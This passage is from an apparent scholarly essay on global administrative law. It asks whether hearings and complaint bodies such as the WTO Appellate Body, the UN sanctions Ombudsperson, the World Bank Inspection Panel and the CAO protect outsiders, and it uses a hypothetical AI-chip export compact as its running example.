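An inspection has to come as a surprise, but a rule that sets the computing threshold for the next three years doesn't. Even for a surprise measure, the need for secrecy usually ends once officials have acted, so they could hold a hearing then. The argument from speed therefore more often supports a later hearing, or one with some evidence withheld, than no hearing at all.

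### What general law already requires

General international law requires more of states than some lawyers suggest when they say that states owe outsiders only what treaties and general law require. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned approaching ships. No treaty between Albania and Britain required the warning. The court relied instead on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

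Later courts built on this and on older pollution cases. A state must make reasonable efforts, known as due diligence, to prevent significant harm across its borders, but it doesn't have to guarantee the result. The Court's climate opinion applied the same duty. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out what the duty involves for hazardous but lawful activities. The state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation and assess the risk. If the assessment points to significant harm abroad, that state should notify the states likely to suffer it, share information and consult them. If they can't agree, it may go ahead but must take their interests into account.

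That comes close to the procedures GAL's supporters want, and it rests on law that defenders of consent already accept. It also has some force before any harm occurs. In a 2015 judgment, the Court found that Costa Rica had broken general international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the environmental risk to Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. But the only remedy Nicaragua received on this point was a declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully, so Costa Rica faced little penalty for the breach.

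Country B could use these rules to ask the compact's members how they assess the training runs they license. But the Commission's articles are not a treaty, and states accept some parts as custom more readily than others. The articles also cover only harm through physical consequences, so they might apply to an AI system that disabled a power station's cooling but probably not to one that caused a run on Country B's banks. Finally, they let a state withhold information vital to its national security, although it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can.

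The full consent position therefore offers Country B quite a lot. Under it, Country C has no duty to cooperate, but it gets no clear right to correct the list. Country A gets almost nothing, because being unable to buy something is not cross-border harm.

### A hearing that leaves the decision alone

Suppose the five governments gave Country A the hearing anyway. *Co-option and Resistance* (2005), by the Indian international lawyer B.S. Chimni, gives reason to think the hearing might do harm. Chimni holds that international institutions have an "imperial character" and mostly serve a class of people across many countries whose wealth comes from global business. GAL's founders define their subject as procedure and set aside the content of the rules. If the rules are unjust, better procedure, such as a hearing, can legitimise them and give a false impression that institutions have become responsive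 to developing countries.

Chimni's best evidence is what followed the Shrimp/Turtle ruling, which GAL's supporters cite with approval. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles in the way it required, without first giving those countries a hearing. Chimni reads the ruling as requiring the United States to negotiate but not to reach agreement, so an exporter could not prevent a unilateral ban. He quotes the trade lawyer Greg Shaffer, who reports that the State Department revised its procedures to meet the appeal body's criteria but still required the American turtle device. Earlier trade panels, in disputes over tuna and dolphins, had rejected such unilateral measures, so in his view the exporters lost a substantive protection when the ruling added a procedural one.

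The revised American rules did give exporters some room, because they accepted foreign programmes that were comparable in effectiveness. But the case still shows how a powerful state can satisfy a procedural test and keep nearly all of its policy. The five governments could do the same by inviting Country A to comment on the chip ban, publishing a careful reply and leaving the ban in place. They could then claim, as they couldn't before, that the ban came from a fair process.

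Chimni also doubts that the people who most need these procedures can use them. Developing countries are full members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, but many could not pay for travel to its meetings, which might number twenty a year around the world. Food companies also played a large part in framing the standards. A trust fund that began work in 2004 helped 37 countries take part, about a fifth of them for the first time. Newcomers then found that members rarely reopened agreed standards. Complying was also expensive. Sri Lanka's government estimated that training its 70,000 spice traders would cost about $1.95 million, but it had budgeted only $24,000.

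This is a problem of resources, and a defender of GAL might answer that richer members should pay. Kingsbury reports a problem that is harder to fix with money. Pharmaceutical companies successfully pushed for extensive GAL procedures in two trade agreements to strengthen their patent protection and constrain governments. In those agreements, rights to notice, comment and review gave another tool to firms that already had lawyers. Some European campaign groups have come to see transparency and participation clauses in trade deals as licences for business to lobby.

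### Whose law is it?

Other critics ask where the procedures came from. In *Global Administrative Law*, Harlow (2006) examined four possible sources of common principles: national administrative law, the rule-of-law values that free traders promote, the good-governance standards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and human rights. She concluded that a universal set of principles is hard to identify and not especially desirable. In her view, administrative law is mainly a Western construct that protects Western interests, and it may harm developing economies. She also worried that courts and tribunals turn political questions into legal ones when they develop GAL.

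Harlow's second worry has some force in Country A's case. Whether a few states should control a technology that everyone may come to need is a political question. A tribunal that asked only whether the authority had given notice and reasons would not address it, and Country A's diplomats might spend years arguing about notice and reasons instead. The point about Western origins is weaker by itself, because if Country A wants its objections answered, it may not care where the practice began.

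In *Naming Global Administrative Law* (2005), the international law scholar Susan Marks begins with how a name can create a public issue. When people began to call secret abductions and killings in Latin America "disappearance", they turned scattered private histories into something that others could investigate and oppose. A name can also hide things. Marks says that "global administrative law" gives its object a solidity that "risks putting in the shade disputes over process, agency, and orientation" (quoted in Xavier 2017, *Top Heavy*). Calling the authority's chip policy "administration" could have this effect, because the word suggests that officials are applying an agreed policy, when Country A disputes the policy and never agreed to it.

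Danielle Rached, in *Doomed Aspiration of Pure Instrumentality* (2014), argues that GAL cannot be the neutral instrument it is meant to be. Under the compact, for example, someone has to decide whether the authority will answer to chip manufacturers, the five parliaments or Country A, and by what standard. The authority may easily meet a standard of accident prevention, but it fails a standard of fair access to technology, whatever its procedures are. A lawyer who recommends more accountability without making these choices will in practice strengthen whoever is already best placed to demand it.

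Xavier goes further and says that administrative law's history should make people wary of exporting it. In Canada, officials of the agency responsible for Indigenous peoples helped take children from their families for residential schools. Administrative law empowered such agencies as well as restraining them. His international example is the UN tribunal for the Rwandan genocide, which suspended a defence investigator in 2001 after prosecutors investigated him as a possible perpetrator. The defence lawyers asked for judicial review. The tribunal's president applied the ordinary tests, found the decision reasonable and dismissed the request.

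A GAL scholar could cite this as an example of review working. Xavier replies that such review did not make the tribunal accountable to the local population, who could take part in its work only as witnesses. He is right about that, but the example is a weak test because nobody designed the review of a staffing decision to make the tribunal answer to a population. It does show that an institution can accumulate examples of good procedure that all leave out the people it most affects.

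### What the reformers conceded

GAL's founders anticipated much of this. Kingsbury and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the charge that the institutions were imperial was "certainly plausible". They also said that most of the reforms then proposed would increase accountability to populations, businesses and states in the North, and might deepen existing divisions and weaken the institutions most likely to help disadvantaged groups. They suggested that effective participation by developing countries might be more urgent than giving rich ones another channel of influence. Kingsbury and Donaldson (2012), in *Global Administrative Law*, likewise acknowledge the criticism that a focus on process accepts current inequalities and favours small reforms over radical ones.

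These large concessions change what a supporter of GAL can claim. Besides showing that a body has become more transparent or hears more comments, a supporter has to ask who reads the documents and who sends the comments. By 2020 Kingsbury thought that struggles in each case partly determined whether the procedures were window-dressing or a useful tool for the powerless. Progressive campaigners had used the procedures successfully in some regulatory programmes but failed in many others.

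The critics do not reject the procedures outright. Chimni welcomes GAL as "a very limited tool of resistance and change", and he thinks it most promising where the underlying law already favours the weak. The UN refugee agency decides individual asylum claims in about 80 countries, mostly in the developing world. Campaign groups complained in 2004 that it used secret evidence, gave rejected applicants no reasons and offered no independent appeal. The next year it published procedural standards that recognised the need to give reasons and the importance of legal aid, but it made no concession on secret evidence and created no independent appeals body. Even a written reason may help someone facing deportation a great deal, because a lawyer can challenge it.

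His examples from India suggest that the difference lies in whether an organised group uses information or a right to participate to put pressure on officials who have reason to fear it. In 2005, Delhi residents complained that the city's government had raised electricity prices by ten percent without consulting them, even though it had won a UN award for a citizen participation scheme. The government withdrew the increase after residents' associations protested. In a Rajasthan village in 2001, people read the public works accounts painted on a council wall and exposed about seven million rupees' worth of fraud and non-existent works.

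Chimni draws on such cases to identify seven conditions under which GAL could help. They include money and technical help for developing countries, a global right to information, teams of outside monitors and active social movements. The most demanding are that the underlying rules be progressive and have a strong human rights element. The compact could meet the practical conditions if its members paid for them, but it would fail the most demanding ones for Country A, because the compact's rules exist partly to keep chips away from such countries.

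Scholars disagree about whether the conditions now hold more widely. About a decade later, Lorenzo Casini, an Italian scholar of the field, wrote that many of them had been met. Xavier calls Chimni's original endorsement tepid and objects that Casini's account misses important nuances in the arguments Chimni has made throughout his career. But some support from the South has been warmer than the critics suggest. Kingsbury recalls that in 2008 South Africa's finance minister, Trevor Manuel, called GAL "an idea whose time has come", citing his experience of poor decision-making in several international financial bodies. Manuel, however, had a seat in those bodies. Chimni's 2017 book also includes adherence to GAL in its programme for more democratic global institutions.

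### Does openness make people accept an institution?

The charge of co-option, that fair procedure props up unequal rule, can be true only if fair procedure makes people more willing to accept an institution even when its decisions stay the same. Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether fair procedure increases acceptance. They give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of an international body and compare how the groups judge it.

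Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, studied whether involving outside groups makes people more supportive of global climate policy. They found that excluding such groups lowered support, and that people favoured involving environmental organisations and scientific institutions but not business. Changing who could take part affected support more than the practice itself did, so a body that shuts out groups it used to admit may lose more support than one that never admitted them.

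In *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, Gampfer (2013) suggested that governments could increase support for ambitious climate policy by involving civil society more. Supporters of such policy will find this encouraging, but Chimni's readers may notice that it recommends participation as a way to win support for what governments already want to do.

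Procedure is only part of what people judge. In an experiment, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, found that both procedure (how a body decides) and performance (what it achieves) affected how legitimate people thought international bodies were. The experiment ran in four countries in different world regions and covered bodies dealing with the economy, security and climate. It distinguished democratic, technocratic and fair qualities within both procedure and performance.

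*Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, a summary of the findings, reports that these qualities mattered for the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund, though no single one was decisive. They did not matter for the UN climate body, where people's existing beliefs about climate change probably determined their attitudes. This is in tension with the finding that excluding civil society reduces support for climate governance. The treatments may explain some of the difference, since a report that particular groups have been shut out is more concrete than a general description of an institution's qualities. Still, giving outsiders a hearing may not raise support for every kind of body. If AI becomes as divisive as climate change, opinions about the compact may not depend much on how it treats Country A.

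Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2019), in *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?*, asked whether people object when states hand more power to an international body. The amount of authority did not seem to matter in itself, but people's views correlated with how good they thought the body's procedures and results were. Anderson and colleagues infer that global institutions could gain more authority if both were of high quality. The critics could cite this inference as support, since it treats good procedure as a condition for giving powerful institutions more power. Opinions about procedure may also follow from opinions about the institution, since people who already like a body tend to think well of how it works.

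Public opinion of an institution also depends on who praises or criticises it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, showed messages about five international organisations to almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups moved opinion more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. It made no difference whether the message concerned procedure or performance. This limits how far an institution can legitimise itself by advertising its hearings, because a respected campaign group that calls them a sham is likely to be more persuasive. It also gives the institution a reason to offer such groups a role in its work, since they may then be slower to criticise it.

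Together these experiments make the first part of the co-option claim plausible for some institutions. They don't establish the second part, because respondents who are told that a body is open may assume that openness improves its decisions. To test whether hearings raise approval even when they have no effect, researchers would have to tell some people that outsiders had a hearing and changed the decision, and tell others that the hearing changed nothing. If approval rose equally in both groups, the critics would have strong evidence, but they would still need to show that greater approval reduces the pressure to change the underlying rules, which a single survey can't do. If approval rose only in the first group, hearings that change nothing would be a poor way to win support.

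The experiments provide even less evidence about people whom an institution shuts out. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the UN climate convention, so most respondents were judging bodies in which their own governments had at least some voice. A similar study in the compact's five member states could test whether voters there think better of the chip ban when they learn that Country A had a hearing, but it wouldn't show whether anyone in Country A thought the hearing was fair. People in Country A could easily think worse of the ban if they watched their government argue its case well and lose for reasons that the five had settled on beforehand.

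## Whether courts and complaint panels have protected outsiders

The records of courts and complaint panels can sometimes show whether a hearing changed a decision, which surveys can't. They usually include what the complainant wanted and what the court or panel ordered, and we can often find out what the government or institution did next. Three records are long enough to follow in this way: a trade dispute over shrimp, the challenges to the UN's terrorism blacklist, and the World Bank's complaint system.

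### Shrimp/Turtle: a new procedure and the same ban

Sea turtles drown in shrimp trawlers' nets, but a turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch, lets most of them out. The United States made its own trawlers use the device, and in 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which barred imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles unless the American government certified the exporting country. The State Department first applied the law only to the Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave countries there three years to adapt. Then environmental groups sued, and at the end of 1995 an American court ordered the department to enforce the law worldwide by May 1996, which gave Asian exporters about four months to adapt.

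India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand had no say in any of this. But they and the United States belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can take trade disputes to a panel and then to the Appellate Body. In October 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade. It still ruled against the United States, because it found that officials had applied the ban in a way that discriminated arbitrarily and unjustifiably between countries.

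Part of the problem was that American officials had negotiated seriously with countries in the western hemisphere but not with the four complainants. They had also required every country to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever the conditions in its own waters. The remaining faults were procedural. A country that applied for certification had no formal chance to be heard or to answer the arguments against it. If officials turned it down, they did not notify it individually or give written reasons, and it had no way to have the refusal reviewed.

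The United States then had to bring its measure into line with the ruling, but could choose how. The WTO Appellate Body later recorded that the United States did not amend Section 609, so the import ban stayed in effect. Chang (2013) explains that the State Department instead issued new guidelines in 1999 to address the faults the judges had identified. The guidelines required officials to tell a country their preliminary view, let it respond, explain a refusal and reconsider on request. A country could also qualify with a programme different from the American one if that programme protected turtles about as well.

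Malaysia went back to the WTO and argued that the United States could not keep the ban without an international agreement that allowed it. Malaysia lost in 2001. IATP, an American institute that follows trade policy, reported at the time that the United States could keep the ban as long as it made "ongoing serious good faith efforts" to reach an agreement on turtles in the region.

The outcome is weaker evidence for Chimni's criticism of procedural review than it looks, because the judges never thought the policy itself was forbidden. If a court finds a decision lawful but the process behind it unfair, one would expect officials to change the procedure and keep the decision. The case would show that review is powerless only if the judges had condemned the ban and the United States had kept it anyway.

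### Strangers to a dispute

The four exporters were outsiders to American lawmaking, but they had rights as parties at the WTO. Trade rulings also affect many outsiders who are not parties. Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017), in *The Law of Strangers*, include third states, individuals and companies among these "strangers". They consider how an international court can help strangers, either by requiring states to take more account of them when making national policy or by letting them into its own proceedings. From a close study of WTO rulings, they conclude that regard for strangers has played a significant part in the WTO system since it began in 1995.

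Shrimp/Turtle contains an example of each. The duty to hear exporting countries and give them reasons changed how American officials had to treat foreigners. The Appellate Body also held that a panel may consider uninvited briefs from campaign groups, which gave environmentalists a way to speak in a dispute between governments.

Both steps have limits. A panel can ignore a campaign group's brief even though it is allowed to read it. And the right to a hearing belonged to the exporting country, so a Malaysian trawler crew could use it only if the Malaysian government chose to argue their case. Judges also have more grounds to consider outsiders' interests at the WTO than under most other treaties, because its members had already agreed to let judges examine their trade measures and had usually promised one another not to bar foreigners from their markets without a good reason.

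### Kadi and the UN's terrorism list

Review of the UN's terrorism list removed many people from the list but did much less to change how the Security Council adds people to it.

The UN Security Council has used sanctions against named individuals only since 2000. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, trace them to the 1990s, when broad sanctions on Iraq caused great suffering among ordinary people, so governments looked for more precise measures. The designers assumed that the targets would be politicians and other prominent figures. A senior UN official admitted that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". After the attacks of September 2001, the committee that listed suspected associates of al-Qaida added many people, a lot of whom held no public office.

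In October 2001, the UN Security Council's Al-Qaida and Taliban sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, which required every UN member to freeze his assets. He had no hearing beforehand and no UN court to go to afterwards. From 2002 he could ask the state where he lived or held citizenship to take up his case with the state that had proposed his listing, but the government he asked could decline.

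Kadi could sue in Europe because the European Union had copied the UN's list into its own regulation, and EU law lets people challenge a regulation that directly targets them. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005 because states' duties under the UN Charter take priority over their other treaties. The European Court of Justice reversed that decision in 2008. It reasoned that it was reviewing an EU regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that the EU could not freeze someone's property without telling him why or giving him a real chance to contest it. The same judgment covered a Swedish foundation in the Al-Barakaat network.

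The court gave the EU three months to repair the regulation before it lapsed. Officials sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for his listing, considered his reply and listed him again. This first response resembled the American one in Shrimp/Turtle, which also added a little procedure and left the result unchanged. Kadi sued again, and this time the judges also examined whether there was evidence for at least one of the stated reasons. They found none, and he won. The court dismissed the last appeals in 2013, after the UN committee had removed him from its own list in 2012.

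European courts could not take a name off the UN's sanctions list, but they could force European governments to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own highest court. Biersteker and van den Herik describe a fear at the time that Europe would stop enforcing the sanctions and other countries would follow. The Council changed its procedures during the litigation. In 2006 it created the Focal Point, an office that passes on requests for removal without judging their merits. European courts wanted more, and in December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson for the terrorism list.

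### What the Ombudsperson has changed

The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, interviews the petitioner and sends the committee a full report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless all fifteen members of the Council agree to reject it, which they have never done, according to Biersteker and van den Herik. The Council still makes the formal decision, but it is very hard for one hostile government to keep a name on the list.

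By 26 September 2024, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had accepted 111 petitions. The committee had decided 102 of them through the full process, granting 71 and refusing 31. Few international bodies have reversed so many of their own decisions at the request of those they had targeted. The granted petitions led the committee to remove 66 individuals and 28 organisations from its list.

Petitions seem to have become less likely to succeed. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) had reported 65 petitions granted out of 88, so only six of the next fourteen succeeded. Perhaps the people with the weakest cases against them applied first, leaving harder cases for later, but fourteen decisions are too few to tell.

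The Ombudsperson's office asks whether the information it has gathered gives a sufficient basis for listing someone now, and doesn't review the original decision. A petitioner can therefore leave the list because he has changed his life, without anyone deciding whether the committee was right to list him. The Ombudsperson acknowledged in the office's 2024 report that petitioners had no due process when the committee listed them. The UN now publishes a summary of its reasons for each listing, which is some improvement, but people still learn of the case against them only after they have been listed.

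The office also depends on the governments whose decisions it examines. In the two cases it completed during the six months before September 2024, seven states did not answer its requests for information. The UN's shortage of cash made it difficult to plan interviews with petitioners, and the Ombudsperson said he still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat. But in 2024 the Council gave petitioners the right to receive the report on their case, with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary.

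People on the UN's other sanctions lists can't use the Ombudsperson. These lists, which concern matters such as armed conflicts and nuclear proliferation, together contain most of the people and organisations now under UN sanctions. Biersteker and van den Herik say the Council limited the office to the terrorism list partly because most of the lawsuits involved that list. The Council offered independent review where courts had put pressure on it to do so, and much less elsewhere.

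Lawsuits from people on other lists became more common in the 2010s, and many governments came to favour extending the Ombudsperson's mandate. In 2022 the Council said it intended to consider this for its new sanctions on Haiti. A year later it mentioned only developing fair procedures, including through the Focal Point. In July 2024 it strengthened the Focal Point considerably and set up a working group on sanctions, but Biersteker and van den Herik still see a gap between the two systems.

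Kadi's victory also did nothing for the Somali families who had relied on the Al-Barakaat network because, unlike the network, they had no listing of their own to challenge.

### Complaining to the World Bank

The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after years of protest over projects such as the dams on India's Narmada river, which displaced large numbers of people. It was the first body of its kind at an international organisation. Two or more people in the borrowing country can complain if they believe that a project the Bank finances has harmed them, or probably will harm them, because the Bank broke its own policies. They must usually raise the matter with the Bank's management first.

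The Inspection Panel has three members and reports to the board, not to management. It can't start an investigation until the board approves. In April 2026, the board accepted the Panel's advice to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate a forest project in Indonesia. If the complainants and the borrower prefer to negotiate, a separate Dispute Resolution Service can mediate for up to eighteen months. Otherwise the Panel examines whether the Bank followed its policies and whether any breach caused harm. Management then writes an action plan for the board to consider.

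These powers are modest even by the standards of development banks. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) says that the Panel, unlike comparable bodies, can't recommend how to remedy a breach, and has only a limited power to check whether management carries out its plan. The Panel also examines only what the Bank did. If the Bank followed all its rules, the Panel can't find a breach, even if the borrowing government mistreated villagers or the rules themselves are poor.

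The definition of who may complain leaves out some outsiders. Someone harmed by the Bank's refusal to finance a clinic can't complain, because there is no project. It is unclear whether people across a border from a project can complain. The Task Force mentions that management recently challenged the Panel for admitting such a complaint, and that the dispute reached the board.

In The Conversation's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* (2026), Danny Bradlow and David Hunter, two lawyers who campaigned for the Panel, count 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries. When the Panel turned 25, it had investigated only 36 of the 128 complaints it had received, according to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. In the 2025 financial year it received eight new complaints and registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's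 *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

Eight complaints a year is very few for a bank that lends all over the world. The Task Force found that people have great difficulty learning that the Panel exists. Borrowers don't have to tell them about it, and villagers may not know that the Bank is paying for the road or dam. The Bank's complaints procedure is also more complicated than those of other development banks. The low number could also mean that most projects harm nobody, or that management's own grievance service, which handles hundreds of complaints a year, resolves most problems.

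### Do complaints alter projects or lending?

The Task Force concluded that many investigations had led management to act, and that several had changed how the Bank manages environmental and social harm. It relied mainly on interviews and a sample of cases, which are weak evidence of how often complainants got what they needed. One complainant told the Task Force that the action plan had not addressed the community's main concerns. In Bolivia, the Panel traced the harm from a road project to management's failure to follow its own policies. Yet the affected communities say they have had no redress, according to the Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance*. Bradlow and Hunter are more positive about a case in Uganda, where a road project had put women and children at risk.

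Complaints may affect later projects more than the ones they are about. The political scientist Mark Buntaine, who studied civil society claims at the Bank in a 2015 article, argues in his book *Giving Aid Effectively* (2016) that evidence of past failures can lead development banks to avoid the kinds of project that have gone badly in a country, provided member states use it to make such projects harder to approve. On this account, complainants mainly supply information, and the governments on the board decide whether to use it.

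That would be a real effect, but it would help only some outsiders. If the Bank stops financing dams in a country after a complaint, villagers in the next valley may keep their land, but those who complained have already lost theirs, and people who wanted the electricity go without it. It is also hard to tell from lending figures whether complaints caused the change, because the failures that provoke them may make a bank more cautious anyway.

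### When the board disagrees with its watchdog

A separate body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), handles complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. It is easier to use than the Panel, doesn't need the board's permission to investigate and can recommend remedies. In the 2026 financial year it had 46 open cases, compared with the Panel's ten. These advantages still depend on the board, as a recent dispute shows.

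In 2022, campaigners complained to the CAO on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had borrowed from microfinance lenders in which the IFC had invested. In a report published on 24 June 2026, the CAO found extensive harm and concluded that the IFC had not met its obligations to protect poor and vulnerable people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026). ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reported that IFC management disputed the CAO's authority. Management held that the policies the CAO had applied did not cover microfinance.

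The board sided with management. In a statement published the same day, it said there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). It still approved a special plan for the 18 complainants. The IFC would hire someone to help them renegotiate their loans and would support their use of Cambodia's own complaint services, and the CAO would monitor the plan. The next day, the head of the CAO announced her resignation in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026). Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026) reports that more than a hundred organisations and experts objected.

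The board then told the CAO to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the board had discussed the policy. The CAO's notice (2026) lists ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

The board's decision is partly defensible, because whether a policy on environmental and social harm covers aggressive debt collection is open to interpretation, and a board has some claim to say what its own policies mean. But the board also approves the IFC's investments, so it was ruling on its own responsibility. The 18 borrowers got some help, though much less than campaigners wanted, and lost the finding that the IFC had done wrong. Later complainants can't rely on that finding and, for now, can't get a hearing.

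The same month, the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the CAO into one mechanism. World Bank Group (2026) says the new mechanism will be independent of management, report directly to the boards and be simpler to use, and that the existing bodies will continue under their current rules in the meantime. A merger could help complainants, who now have to work out which arm of the Group financed a project. It could also apply the CAO's simpler admission rules to complaints about the Bank.

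Critics worry mainly because the boards voted before anyone had written the new rules. The Bretton Woods Project complains in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the Task Force's final report became public only after the decision, so campaign groups couldn't see what had changed since the draft. Bradlow and Hunter had wanted to keep a three-member panel for investigations, because three people can resist pressure from management better than one. The Task Force itself had found no crisis in the existing system.

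### Jam v. IFC: getting past immunity

Internal complaint bodies also help an international organisation defend its immunity in court, as *Waite and Kennedy* suggested. In Urgewald's *We Fear the Demise of Accountability at the World Bank Group* (2026), five campaign groups say that people who ask why the Bank should have immunity are pointed to the Panel and the CAO. The Task Force also lists support for the institutions' immunities as a benefit of these bodies.

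*Jam v. IFC* arose after the internal remedy failed. In 2008 the IFC lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat, India. Local fishers and farmers said the plant's hot discharge and coal dust had damaged their catch, crops and water. They complained to the CAO, which found in 2013 that the IFC had not properly supervised the environmental and social risks. Little changed on the coast, and Bradlow and Hunter cite an ignored CAO finding about an Indian coal plant as one of the system's failures.

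In 2015 the villagers sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. Two lower courts dismissed the case, ruling that the IFC had complete immunity, but in 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. An American law of 1945 gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in American courts over some commercial activities. The Court held that international organisations' immunity had narrowed in the same way.

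The villagers still lost, because the exception applies only if a lawsuit is based on commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. A lower court decided that theirs was based on how a company had run a power plant in India, even though IFC officials had approved and supervised the loan from Washington. An appeal court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022.

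The ruling on immunity may help other claimants, such as a contractor with a claim over work done in Washington. People harmed by a distant project will usually face the same difficulty as the villagers, because the harm happens where the project is. An organisation can also have wider immunity under its own founding treaty. The villagers had both an internal finding and a Supreme Court judgment in their favour, and neither produced any compensation.

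### Is standing somewhere else the explanation?

One explanation for these results is that outsiders succeed when they have standing, a recognised right to bring a case, in a forum other than the body that harmed them. The shrimp-exporting countries were not represented in Congress, but they could bring a case at the WTO because they were members. Kadi had no rights before the Security Council but had some in the European courts.

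| Complainant | Had no say in | Could complain to | Cost of ignoring that forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp exporters | American lawmaking | The WTO | Lawful trade retaliation | New procedure and some flexibility; the ban stayed |
| Kadi | The Security Council | EU courts, later the Ombudsperson | Europe might stop enforcing sanctions | Removal from the list |
| People on other UN lists | The Security Council | The Focal Point and some courts | Lower so far, with fewer lawsuits | A stronger Focal Point, but no Ombudsperson |
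| People harmed by World Bank projects | The Bank's lending | The Inspection Panel | Mostly criticism | Action plans in many cases, with uneven redress |
| Cambodian borrowers | The IFC's investments | The CAO | Mostly criticism | Some help for 18 people; other cases suspended |
| Mundra villagers | The IFC's lending | The CAO, then American courts | Criticism, then possible damages | A narrower immunity and no compensation |

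The explanation accounts well for who got a hearing, but that is nearly true by definition, since nobody wins a case that no forum will hear. It accounts less well for what happened next. The Cambodian borrowers and the Mundra villagers both had a forum that accepted their complaint and agreed with them, but neither had one that the IFC had to obey.

What the power-wielder stood to lose by ignoring the forum also helps explain the results. The United States wanted other countries to respect WTO rulings and could have faced retaliation if it did not comply. The Security Council has no police or banks of its own, so it needed European governments to freeze the money. The IFC's board could overrule the CAO and risk little more than bad publicity and a resignation. An appeals body that the example compact's five governments created and could overrule would resemble the CAO more than the European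 courts.

Even this account doesn't explain everything. The ban on shrimp survived mainly because of the legal standard the judges applied, and the outcome in Mundra depended on the wording of an American statute. The Inspection Panel is also an exception to the original explanation, because standing resulted from the outsiders' success rather than causing it. The people displaced along the Narmada had no right to bring a case against the Bank anywhere, so they and their allies protested until the Bank created a forum.

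### Cases that left no record

All these examples come from people who found somewhere to complain. Research based on the records of courts and panels will miss those who didn't. This makes the success rates hard to interpret, because people who never applied may have had better or worse cases. About 70 percent of decided petitions to the Ombudsperson succeeded, and more than half of the petitioners had lawyers. But the office says that many listed people don't seem to know it exists, and it received no new petitions in the six months to September 2024.

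The missing cases also differ systematically from the recorded ones. They are likely to include people who are poor, far from a court, or afraid of reprisals from their own government. They also include categories of harm that no forum covers, such as the Somali families' lost income or a loan that the Bank refused to make. Judges did hear a challenge to a refusal to trade in Shrimp/Turtle, but only because the United States had already promised the exporters access to its market. Without that promise, the exporters would have lost just as much, but there would have been no case to study.

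Some successes also leave no record because officials anticipate review. A Bank official who expects a complaint may redesign a dam before anyone files one, and a government may drop a weak proposal to add someone to the terrorism list because it expects the Ombudsperson to question it. If this happens often, the published cases understate what review achieves. To find out which omission matters more, researchers would need to compare similar decisions made with and without the prospect of review, including decisions that nobody challenged.

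## Whether markets, funders, peers and reputation restrain the powerful

People with no court or panel to complain to may still find someone who can penalise a powerful institution or government for ignoring them. Banks can refuse to lend, funders can withhold money, customers can leave, and other governments can criticise. Writers disagree about which of these pressures count as accountability, but researchers can check the effects of any of them much as they would check the effects of a court ruling, by looking at who applied the pressure and what changed afterwards.

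The Financial Action Task Force, the most closely studied case, has changed laws around the world without the power to issue binding orders. The example is discouraging for outsiders, though, because a club of mostly rich states was pressuring them.

### A list that banks enforce

The G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It writes standards for national laws, such as a rule that banks must verify who their customers are. The standards aren't legally binding, and the Task Force can't itself impose sanctions. It has about forty members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book about the Task Force, says that many of these countries joined under pressure. The Task Force told them to comply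 whether or not they had helped make the rules.

The pressure became public in 2000, when FATF began listing countries as non-cooperative. Officials from member governments compared a country's laws with 25 criteria and sent it a draft report. The country could send comments and then meet the reviewers before the members decided. FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* records that the members examined 47 countries and territories and listed 23 non-members, 15 in 2000 and eight in 2001.

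This was a better hearing than Yassin Kadi got before the Security Council froze his assets. A country could correct a mistake about its banking law before anyone published it. But the criteria were already fixed, so a small state had little chance to argue that they didn't suit it or that the club had no right to judge it.

In July 2000 the G-7 Finance Ministers (2000) announced that they and other members were advising their financial institutions to apply "enhanced scrutiny" to transactions involving the first 15.

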